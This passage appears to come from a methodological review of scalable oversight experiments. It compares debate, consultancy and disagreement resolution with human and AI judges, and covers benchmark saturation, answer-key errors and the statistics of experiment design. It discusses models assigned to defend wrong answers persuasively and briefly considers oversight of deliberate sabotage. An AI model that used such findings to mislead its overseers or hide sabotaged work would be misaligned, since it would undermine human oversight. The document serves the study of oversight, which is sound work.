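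The ranking of the judges is also uncertain. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini answered 31 questions correctly and Gemma answered 33, about what guessing among four options would give. Gemma also did better on Humanity's Last Exam but worse on SuperGPQA, so which model was the "weakest judge" depended on the benchmark.

Jiang and colleagues left the second pair of arguing models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, out of this comparison because the judges' ability didn't vary significantly. The results for that pair suggest that a model's accuracy when working alone poorly predicts how well it judges. On the pair's GPQA questions, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma both scored 22.8% alone, but after a debate GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% and Gemma 46.8%. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 8 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 27.5 points with Gemma. Ranking judges by how well they assess arguments on a separate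 set of questions might work better.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges also differ in what they believe before they hear any argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological topics on which roughly half of the participants started out wrong. For example, participants first said whether anyone had developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about US policy in the 1970s, either that the government banned supersonic passenger flights or that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

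Participants chose between the statements again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy as a consultant. The consultant had to defend the wrong statement about half the time. The sample included people with right and wrong beliefs about the general topic, so the researchers could measure how often a protocol corrected mistakes and how often it caused them.

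| Protocol | Starting belief about the topic | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 62% | 70% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20% | 44% | 13 | 2 |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60% | 58% | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 38% | 34% | 6 | 7 |

Debate raised overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Under consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. More people changed their answers under consultancy (34 of 80) than under debate (23 of 92), but the changes under consultancy almost cancelled out.

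People who started with the wrong belief gained 24 points from debate, and people who started with the right belief gained 9. Most of the difference arises because the first group had twice as many initial mistakes to correct. Before the debate, 36 people with the wrong belief had chosen the wrong statement, compared with 18 people with the right belief. After the debate, 13 of the 36 (36%) and 6 of the 18 (33%) corrected their answers. Because these shares are similar, the larger gain is only weak evidence that debate works best on misinformed judges.

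The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than these results may suggest. A significant gain under one protocol and no gain under the other doesn't establish that the two differ. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the minimum detectable effect for groups of this size is about 21 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which gave it more room to improve.

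*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19. Among people sceptical of the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. Debate's final lead of 4.7 points was not significant (*p* = 0.2). The debate group had started 2.7 points ahead, so debate improved accuracy by only 2 points more than consultancy did.

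### Opposite effects in AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. Most of the commercial models already answered many of the questions correctly before debate, which left little room for improvement. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash started at 92.9% and could gain at most about 7 points. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop was not quite significant (*p* = 0.068).

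The researchers gave judge models a right or wrong belief about the topic by writing it into their instructions. The average for Claude Sonnet 4 hides large differences in its results.

| Protocol | Judge given the right belief | Judge given the wrong belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 51.5% → 48% |

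Both averages fell by a few points, and neither change was significant. But debate moved the judge further towards the belief it had been given, while consultancy moved it away, whether the belief was right or wrong. We would expect the consultancy result if the judge sometimes follows the consultant, who is right half the time.

Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% after debate, and from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was given the wrong belief. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since some AI judges did correct their judgements. The judges may also have been confused by instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two.

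Carro and colleagues caution that the commercial judges were not much weaker than the debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Debate may have had little effect because the debaters had little to teach them. However, this doesn't explain the results for three small open-weight models, where the gap in ability was larger. Debate lowered the accuracy of all three when they had no assigned belief, and Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges may have been too weak to assess the arguments. The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the gap is neither too small nor too large, but they didn't vary the gap systematically. People gained from debate despite knowing much less than the debaters, but they differ from AI judges in more than ability.

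### Can people do better than trusting the model?

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than simply trusting a model that was right 75% of the time. Simply trusting the model is the strategy of the hypothetical OpenTrust protocol.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants discussed the questions with GPT-3.5, which answered exactly three of the four correctly. They scored about 55% on their own and 71% after the conversations, which was significantly below the model's 75%.

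People chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's answer was wrong, but they chose a wrong answer about 18% of the time when the model was right. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they gained about 9 percentage points of accuracy by correcting its mistakes and lost about 13 by rejecting its right answers.

Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the overall difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, those who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (*p* < 0.001). Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges and open roles.

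For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave each 48 questions, along with GPT-4's answers and reasoning. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48. Everyone spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, and half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the other group 74% (*p* = 0.19).

The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. Scores varied so little between people that the study could detect a difference as small as about 3 points on these questions. But everyone saw the same 12 wrong answers, so the result may not apply to other kinds of mistakes.

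Online research often made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict it. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so better suggestions might have helped more.

A separate group of ten people did the research without help from AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, a much wider spread than in the other groups. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved people's scores closer to its 75%, but ten people are too few to be sure.

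### Why the model's success rate matters

Even a person who scores higher than the model may not be evaluating its answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers on the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time, that person scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5% without checking any of its reasoning. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person scores 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone.

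In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues suggest that this strategy contributed to a 2022 result from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On MMLU, participants in that experiment were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model at all, and accuracy was lower when conversations were longer. This fits the suggestion, but participants may also have talked longer about questions they found harder.

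Always choosing the stronger model's original answer is also a hard baseline for disagreement resolution to beat. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 argued, always choosing Claude's answer would have scored 64.4% on average, compared with 56.5% for disagreement resolution. With the second pair, always choosing Kimi's answer would have scored 64.9%, compared with 67.6% for disagreement resolution. Choosing the stronger model's answer requires knowing which model is more reliable.

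To be more accurate than simply accepting every answer from a model with success rate *p*, a judge has to reject wrong answers at more than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times the rate at which it rejects right ones. That ratio is 3 when the model is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95%. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people rejected wrong answers at about 2.1 times the rate for right ones. With the same rejection rates, they would have done better than accepting every answer if the model had been right less than about 68% of the time.

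This calculation assumes that people would be just as good at spotting the model's mistakes on questions that are harder for it. Recchia and colleagues want researchers to test protocols across a range of problem difficulty because this assumption may be false. A method that works while people know things the model doesn't could fail once the model knows more and people use it for harder problems.

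## Finding hard questions with correct answers

Testing oversight on harder problems requires questions that strong models often get wrong but whose correct answers are certain. Few datasets contain such questions. Questions that the best models can't answer are usually also hard for the people who write the answer key. A mistake in the key may go unnoticed until an AI is good enough to solve the question.

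Elasky and colleagues rejected at least seven datasets while preparing their 2026 experiments.

| Dataset | Contents | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives where and owns what | Saturated |
| Knights and Knaves | Logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth | Saturated |
| ARC-AGI | Coloured-grid puzzles | Saturated |
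| HumanEval+ | The HumanEval programming problems with additional tests | Saturated |
| BigCodeBench | Python programming tasks | Poor labels |
| APPS | Problems from programming websites | Poor labels |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level mathematics | Poor labels |

The researchers counted a dataset as saturated when models scored about as high as its labels allowed, so the first four datasets may also contain some labeling errors.

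A computer program can generate logic puzzles together with their solutions, which makes correct answers easy to guarantee. Researchers could make the puzzles harder by adding people and clues, but a larger puzzle mostly requires more steps of the same kind, so it would be a poor test of whether a critic can expose a misunderstanding.

Labels can be wrong even if the answer key is right. The answers to Omni-MATH's roughly 4,400 problems can take many forms, so a language model decides whether an answer matches the key. Researchers who cleaned up the dataset compared this grader with a second AI grader. People then checked cases where the two disagreed on clean questions, and the original grader was wrong in 96.4% of them.

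Correcting a dataset's labels is sometimes worth the effort. Elasky and his co-authors did this for IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems that they used in their June mathematics tests.

### How long benchmarks stay hard

In a passage quoted by the blogger Belshaw, the 2023 paper that introduced GPQA reported that GPT-4 scored 39% on its graduate-level science questions, and called them difficult enough for oversight research on much more capable future models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions with the most reliable answers. On 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) with 95.45%, missing only nine questions. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it is saturated.

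ARC-AGI-2, which supplied the puzzles for the May experiment, has unusually trustworthy answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two members of the public without special training. The best system in the 2025 competition scored 24%. On 4 December 2026, the organisers announced a winning score of 91.25% for that year's competition, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other teams also passed 85%.

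These systems had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight model and four graphics processors. The May experiment got about 45 wrong grids per pairing from 120 puzzles, whereas an AI that solved 91.25% of them would supply about ten wrong grids. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the last year of the official contest on this benchmark.

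Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, places an AI in small games whose rules and goals it has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" in July 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that a newer model scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning. A solve rate therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself.

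Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions, according to the research group Epoch AI, and its creators wanted a benchmark that models wouldn't quickly saturate. The top score was 46.44% in a 1 May 2026 table from Scale AI, one of its two creators, according to Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Benchmark | Released | Recent top score | Time until a top score passed 85% |
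|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | November 2023 | 95.5% (September 2026) | about 13 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 46.4% (May 2026) | not reached by May 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 91.3% (December 2026) | at most 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 81.2%, or 100% with preserved reasoning (December 2026) | about 6 months with preserved reasoning |

Coding benchmarks have also had to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists LiveCodeBench, the source of Arcadia's programming problems, among its legacy tests. The company's current coding tests are FrontierCode 2.0, which consists of 132 changes to open-source software, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of 66 tasks that an AI carries out on the command line.

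Both benchmarks are small for comparing protocols. If two protocols led to different outcomes on 20% of the tasks, the minimum detectable effect would be about 11 percentage points on the first and 15 on the second. FrontierCode also relies partly on a language model to grade the work, so an oversight experiment that used it would partly be checking one AI judge's verdicts against another's.

### When the answer key causes most of the failures

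Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and 950 of its answers match the answer key, for a measured accuracy of 95%. The key is wrong on 30 of the questions (3%), so a correct answer to any of those is counted as a failure. Assume that the AI is as accurate on these 30 questions as on the rest, and never gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its true accuracy is then 0.95 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 97.9%. It answers about 29 of the 30 questions correctly, so nearly 60% of its 50 apparent failures are right answers.

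With *e* for the share of wrong labels and *A* for measured accuracy, the general formula is

share of apparent failures that are right answers = *eA* ÷ ((1 − *e*)(1 − *A*)).

| Measured accuracy, with 3% wrong labels | Apparent failures per 1,000 questions | Share that are right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 3% |
| 80% | 200 | 12% |
| 90% | 100 | 28% |
| 95% | 50 | 59% |
| 97% | 30 | 100% |

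The key contains 30 errors in every row. As the AI improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but the false ones remain.

When the AI scores 95%, a judge has only about 21 real errors to catch. If a critic persuades the judge to reject some of the 29 right answers that the answer key marks wrong, the judge's measured accuracy rises although its verdicts have become worse. Keeping only the questions that the AI appears to fail would also raise the share of mislabelled questions from 3% to 60%.

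A 3% error rate is optimistic for some of the hardest benchmarks. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Earlier estimates put its error rate at 7–10%, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its update the following month addressed errors in 42% of them, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

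Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, originally had 50 research-level problems, and 19 of them needed correction or removal. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62%. Some of the apparent headroom on a benchmark like this may therefore come from errors in the answer key.

Humanity's Last Exam also contains many faulty questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions and AI models solve them independently as a further check. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30–40 points higher on the questions that originally had a faulty statement or answer. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, the faulty ones made up roughly a quarter of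 the benchmark (8.5 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.24). If a model scored 46% and failed nearly all the faulty questions, they would account for over 40% of its apparent failures.

Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the questions or answers. It therefore makes sense to start by checking confident answers that the key marks wrong. Deleting these questions without checking them would remove some of the best test cases, because an oversight experiment should include questions on which the AI is confident and wrong.

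Checking only apparent failures misses the opposite error, in which the AI gives a wrong answer that matches the answer key. GPQA Diamond may contain examples. The benchmark directory LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. The top model misses only nine questions. If the estimate is right, the model gave the expected answer to at least seven invalid questions, perhaps by luck or because the public answer key was in its training data. A critic that correctly objected to such an answer would be marked wrong.

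### Making room on an easy benchmark

Researchers can also make a benchmark with reliable answers harder by changing the conditions of the experiment. For reading comprehension, they can hide the text from the judge. Other methods work on a wider range of tasks, but each makes the experiment less like supervising a frontier model.

The simplest approach is to use a weaker AI to argue, since it makes more mistakes. In the May experiment, Qwen3.5-122B wrote about 257 wrong programs and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B wrote about 340. But the smaller model also served as the critic, and in that role it was hardly better than its judge. Debate brought no gain.

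Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Whether debate will work on frontier models depends on which effect is stronger, and an experiment with weak debaters can't show that. Pairing a strong critic with a weak proposer could produce a clearer benefit, but the developer of the newest model usually has no critic much better than the model itself.

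A researcher can instead restrict a strong model, as Arcadia did when it switched off Sonnet's hidden reasoning. A restriction can leave a lot of room for improvement, as the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows. The model keeps its knowledge, but the restriction causes some of its mistakes, such as losing track of what it learned earlier in a game. A critic that catches those mistakes might not catch the ones the model makes in normal use.

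A weaker judge gives the critic more to contribute but doesn't produce more wrong answers. The judge's weakness can also account for most of a protocol's success. In the May experiment, debate's lead fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points with a stronger judge, so the result with the weaker judge couldn't show how much a more competent overseer would gain from debate.

Failure with a weak judge is also hard to interpret. The small Qwen3-4B judge checked programs less often when a critic took part. This might not happen with a human overseer, or with a larger model that is still weaker than the AI it supervises.

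Giving tools only to the AIs that argue creates a gap in ability between them and the judge even on simple questions. In the benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, for example, only the arguing AI has a calculator. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether 17 × 23 is 391 or 381. If the software shows the judge the calculator's output, the judge only has to read it. If the software hides the output, the honest debater can split the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, which the judge can check and add up. Hiding the output is useful because it tests whether a debater can break a calculation into steps that the judge can verify.

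However, a company supervising a frontier model could give the judge a calculator or let it run the code it is judging. An experiment that makes questions hard by withholding such tools doesn't cover the difficult cases, where the AI understands something that the judge wouldn't understand even with the same tools. Tools also make the arguing AI more accurate, so the experimenter may have to assign it wrong answers to defend in order to get enough errors.

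The most direct way to fix the shortage of wrong answers is to plant errors in correct ones. With 950 right programs and 50 wrong ones, a researcher could break 450 of the right ones and have 500 of each. It would be easy to recreate the tree-building bug from the first section by changing the lower limit in a correct program from 2*n* − 1 to *n*. The tests can then confirm that the altered program fails, which also makes the labels more reliable.

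But planted errors don't show how well a critic finds the mistakes a frontier model makes by itself. Such a mistake often starts with a misreading of the problem, and a critic that is a copy of the same model may accept that reading, as in the pilot debate about sharing sweets. A planted error usually sits in a solution whose author understood the problem, so the critic is more likely to notice an inconsistency. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that judges caught wrong answers more easily when the AI had been assigned them than when it had chosen them.

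Planted errors are better suited to testing oversight of deliberate sabotage, where an AI knows the right solution and alters it. But if a person or a weaker model plants the errors, the experiment can't show whether the judge would catch errors that a frontier model had tried to hide.

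## Setting tiers, measures and sample size

After finding questions with reliable answers, a researcher still has to decide which to use, what to measure and how many verdicts to collect. For example, a hypothetical experiment compares debate with open consultancy on a pool of 1,000 programming problems whose tests have already been checked. A stronger model writes the programs and acts as consultant and critic, while a weaker model judges. The researcher wants to be able to detect a fall in the false positive rate from 30% to 20%.

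### Step 1: measure both models

In a pilot, each model attempts every problem eight times. The researcher then counts how many problems fall into each combination of solve rates.

| | Judge model solves it 6–8 times | Judge model solves it 0–5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI solves it 7–8 times | 330 | 90 |
| Stronger AI solves it 2–6 times | 160 | 240 |
| Stronger AI solves it 0–1 times | 10 | 170 |

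The 240 problems in the middle row on the right are the most useful, because the AI writes both correct and incorrect programs for them and the judge will often struggle to tell them apart. The AI also makes plenty of mistakes on the 160 problems to their left, but the judge can probably spot most of those mistakes without help.

The top row has too few mistakes. If the AI succeeds 98% of the time there, one program for each of the 420 problems yields about eight wrong ones. The bottom row has so few correct programs that it can't show whether debate helps the judge tell correct programs from wrong ones or only makes the judge reject more programs.

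Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran into a similar limit when they studied whether training makes a model lose abilities it already has. On 60 competition problems, their model reliably solved only eight, so the smallest loss they could have measured was one in eight, or 12.5%. On an easier set, they measured a loss of 1.2%.

The judge model's solve rate is only a rough guide to how well it judges, so the pilot should also collect some verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts 8% of the wrong programs in the middle row on the left and 30% on the right, and the critic accepts 15% of those on the right. If the judge followed this critic, its acceptance rate on the right would fall by 15 points, so the 10-point target is realistic. If the critic accepted 28%, the researcher would need a better critic or different problems before going further.

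Choosing problems with mixed results also partly protects against faulty tests. *CoverBench* (2024), a benchmark for checking complex claims, selects examples on which models disagree, because at least one model must be wrong regardless of the answer key. A programming problem whose test rejects every correct program ends up in the bottom row of the grid. Ambiguous instructions can still produce mixed results, so the tests still need to be checked.

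### Step 2: fix the tiers, then generate new answers

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a solve rate. If the AI solves a problem 95% of the time, it has about a 6% chance of failing two or more of eight attempts. If the pool contains 300 such problems, about 17 will land in the middle row by chance, and the AI will solve nearly all of them on new attempts. This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for unusual results tends to give more ordinary results the next time.

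Xu and colleagues measured the effect. They had a model attempt 10,999 mathematics problems eight times each and kept 1,163 with solve rates near one half. These problems had an average solve rate of 52.2% in the original attempts and 55.2% in 128 new ones, and their individual rates were more spread out than the researchers had intended. This left fewer problems of medium difficulty, which somewhat reduced the experiment's statistical power. But it didn't bias the results, because the researchers used only the new attempts as their baseline.

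Reusing the pilot's programs would be a mistake. If the AI has a 50% chance of solving each problem, then in eight attempts it will, by chance, solve some problems at most three times and others at least five. A researcher might call the first group hard and the second easy. Only 31% of the programs in the "hard" group are right, compared with 69% in the "easy" group. If debate lowers the false positive rate by 10 points in both groups, accuracy appears to rise by 6.9 points on hard problems and 3.1 points on easy ones. With new programs, half would be right in each group, and both gains would be 5 points.

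Sorting questions by whether the judge got them right can cause an even larger error. For example, a judge might have a 70% chance of being right on every question under either protocol. If the researcher defines hard questions as those the judge got wrong under consultancy, consultancy scores 0% on them and debate scores about 70%.

In the invented experiment, the researcher therefore assigns the tiers after the pilot and has the AI write eight new programs for each problem. Of the 240 mixed problems that are hard for the judge, 220 yield at least one right and one wrong program, as do 150 of the 160 that are easy. For each of these problems, the researcher picks one right and one wrong program at random. A judge that goes only by how difficult a problem looks will then accept as many wrong programs as right ones.

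Predicting difficulty from a task's features requires no attempts, so chance failures can't distort the tiers, but the predictions are imprecise. In Al-Haque and Johnson's study of software tasks, the best statistical models explained 41% of the variation in solve rates, and their typical error was 35 percentage points. By comparison, eight attempts at a problem that the AI solves half the time give a standard error of about 18 points. Predicted tiers can separate most easy tasks from most hard ones, but they are poor at finding mixed tasks. A task with a predicted solve rate of 60% may well be one that the AI always solves or never solves.

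Some of the best predictors, such as how scattered the required changes are, come from the reference solution, so researchers can calculate them only for tasks that somebody has already solved. Features of the codebase alone explained 35% of the variation, and the wording of the task explained only 2.5%. All the attempts came from one model with one set of tools, so different tasks may be difficult for other AIs. Predicted tiers are most useful for narrowing a very large pool of tasks before the pilot.

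Measured tiers don't always carry over to other models either. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used Qwen3.5-27B to set three difficulty levels for its English cipher puzzles. Qwen solved 73%, 55% and 22% of them, while a DeepSeek model solved 93%, 91% and 49%. The levels stayed in the same order, but the middle one was no longer of medium difficulty. Difficulty carried over better in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which kept questions that at least one of seven models had failed. A model not used in the selection scored 59.0% on them, close to the seven models' average of 57.9%. Researchers who replace the proposer or the judge should repeat the pilot.

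### Step 3: choose the measures

For each tier, the researcher reports both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, because similar gains in a single score can come from very different changes in these rates. In the May 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues, adding the critic's opening statement to the answer raised macro-F1 by at least 14 points for both Qwen3.5-35B and Claude Opus 4.5. Qwen's false positive rate on programs fell by 35 points, but Opus's false positive rate on grids rose by 8.5 points. Opus improved only because it accepted far more right grids.

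The main measure in the invented experiment is balanced accuracy. Meeting the 10-point target raises it by 5 points if the false negative rate stays the same.

Another option is the agent score difference, the measure of how far a protocol rewards honesty that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one. They come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If a gullible judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to whichever answer the AI defends, the difference is 0, because the AI is equally persuasive whether it lies or tells the truth. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same debate, and the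 measure reflects how much the judge favours the true answer.

Logarithms can give odd results. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same difference as 0.8 and 0.4, and a probability of 0 makes the score infinite. The researchers therefore used a version based on squared errors in their experiment. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)), which ranges from −2 to 2. For a judge that only accepts or rejects answers, the average score is twice Youden's *J*.

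They tested the measure on 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 arguing.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.229 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate beat the judge alone by 0.13 to 0.19, about 17–25% of the distance between the judge's score and the maximum of 2. The researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative, and this lead is much less certain than the large gap between debate and consultancy.

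As with assigned roles, researchers can use the measure on questions that the stronger AI nearly always gets right, but not on questions that are too easy for the judge. If the judge alone scores 1.9 out of a possible 2, no protocol can add more than 0.1.

The measure also assumes that an AI told to defend a false answer behaves like one that wants to deceive. Because it is an average, it can hide rare failures. A protocol that scores 1.9 on 99 questions and −2 on the hundredth still averages 1.86. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst cases, since a single piece of dangerous code that gets past the judge could cause serious harm.

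### Step 4: compare verdicts on the same answers

The researcher now checks whether the sample is large enough. Suppose debate changes 20% of the verdicts on wrong programs and 4% of those on right ones, so that 12% of all pairs are discordant. Detecting a 5-point gain in balanced accuracy then takes about 2.8² × 0.12 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 376 programs, or 188 problems with two programs each. The tier that is hard for the judge has 220 problems, which is enough.

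Some verdicts will change by chance even though the judge sees the same programs under both protocols. Running consultancy twice shows how many. Xu and colleagues gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, using a setting that should produce the same answer each time. On the second run, the model solved six problems it had failed on the first and failed nine it had solved.

Comparing an unchanged model with itself once may not be enough to check a rule for counting newly solved problems. One rule that Xu and colleagues considered counted none in a single such comparison, but over 110 comparisons it wrongly counted 5.8% of the problems that had been out of reach.

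*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that adds positive controls, which are conditions with a known effect. In a debate experiment, the control could be a critic that has seen an input on which the program fails. If even this critic doesn't lower the false positive rate, the experiment probably couldn't have detected the benefit of an ordinary critic.

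Suppose the invented experiment passes these checks and gives the following results for wrong programs.

| Tier | Accepted under consultancy | Accepted under debate | Verdicts corrected by debate | Verdicts made wrong by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the judge (220 programs) | 66 (30%) | 44 (20%) | 33 | 11 |
| Easy for the judge (150 programs) | 12 (8%) | 6 (4%) | 10 | 4 |

Among the right programs in the hard tier, debate corrects four wrong verdicts and makes four right ones wrong, so the false negative rate stays at 5%. Balanced accuracy rises from 82.5% to 87.5%, a statistically significant gain (*p* < 0.01). Since the two programs for a problem aren't independent, the researcher should resample whole problems when calculating the interval around this gain.

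The fall in the false positive rate is significant in the hard tier (*p* = 0.001) but not in the easy one (*p* = 0.18). This doesn't establish that debate helps more in the hard tier. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistaken inference among the reasons why so many studies seem to find such differences. The proper test is an interaction test, which compares the two effects directly. The false positive rate fell by 10 points in the hard tier and 4 in the easy one, and the 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −1.5 to 13.5, so the effect could be the same in both tiers.

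Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting an overall effect. If two tiers are equally large, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect therefore takes 16 times the sample, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. In the invented experiment, reliably detecting a 6-point interaction would take about 640 wrong programs per tier, each from a different problem. The pool doesn't contain that many, so the researcher should treat the comparison between tiers as exploratory.

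The direction of an interaction can depend on the scale. Debate helps more in the hard tier when measured in percentage points, but it lowers the odds that the judge accepts a wrong program by 42% in the hard tier and 52% in the easy one. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with odds, so its interaction term would indicate that debate helps more in the easy tier. Percentage points are better when the question is how many errors the judge misses, and the researcher should choose a scale before seeing the results.

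More tests also mean more chances of a false positive. Elasky and colleagues made about 30 comparisons in their May paper. If debate had no effect in any of them, one or two would still be expected to reach *p* < 0.05.

Holm's method corrects for this within a group of tests. With five tests, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. In the five main comparisons, the third-smallest *p*-value was 0.003, well below 0.05 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.017, but the fourth was 0.23. The three significant gains therefore remain significant after the correction.

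The software library *evalci* applies such a correction to every pair of models, not only to the comparisons a researcher might prefer to report. In the invented experiment, the researcher names one main test beforehand, the gain in balanced accuracy in the hard tier, and corrects the remaining tests as a group.

### When no difference appears

Debate's effect in the easy tier was not significant, but that doesn't show that the two protocols are equivalent there. To show equivalence, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance and show that the true difference very probably lies within it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends two one-sided tests, a standard method that amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the difference fits inside the margin. In the easy tier, this interval runs from about 0 to 8 points, so with a margin of 5 points the researcher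 could claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

The number of questions needed for 80% power, assuming that the true difference is zero, is

questions needed ≈ 2.49² × share of discordant pairs ÷ margin².

In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of a language model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 questions, although one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of them. Showing that the two were equivalent to within 2 points would have taken 2,730 questions. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched the original, and none had stated in advance how small a difference would count as a match.

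*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that the data support. For the two pairings in which debate showed no gain in May, this method gives a margin of about 3.4 points of macro-F1 for gpt-oss and 3.0 for the weaker Qwen pairing. Readers can then decide whether a difference of that size would matter.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In *NOLLI*, four models' scores differed significantly between English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's margin of 10.

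Equivalence is easiest to show on a saturated benchmark. If the protocols lead to different outcomes on only 2% of the questions, about 309 questions are enough to establish equivalence to within 2 points. But the protocols may agree only because the judge already catches almost every error. A claim of equivalence is therefore informative only if the researcher also shows that a better protocol could have raised the score, for example with a positive control.

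### Step 5: reweight the tiers to the expected use

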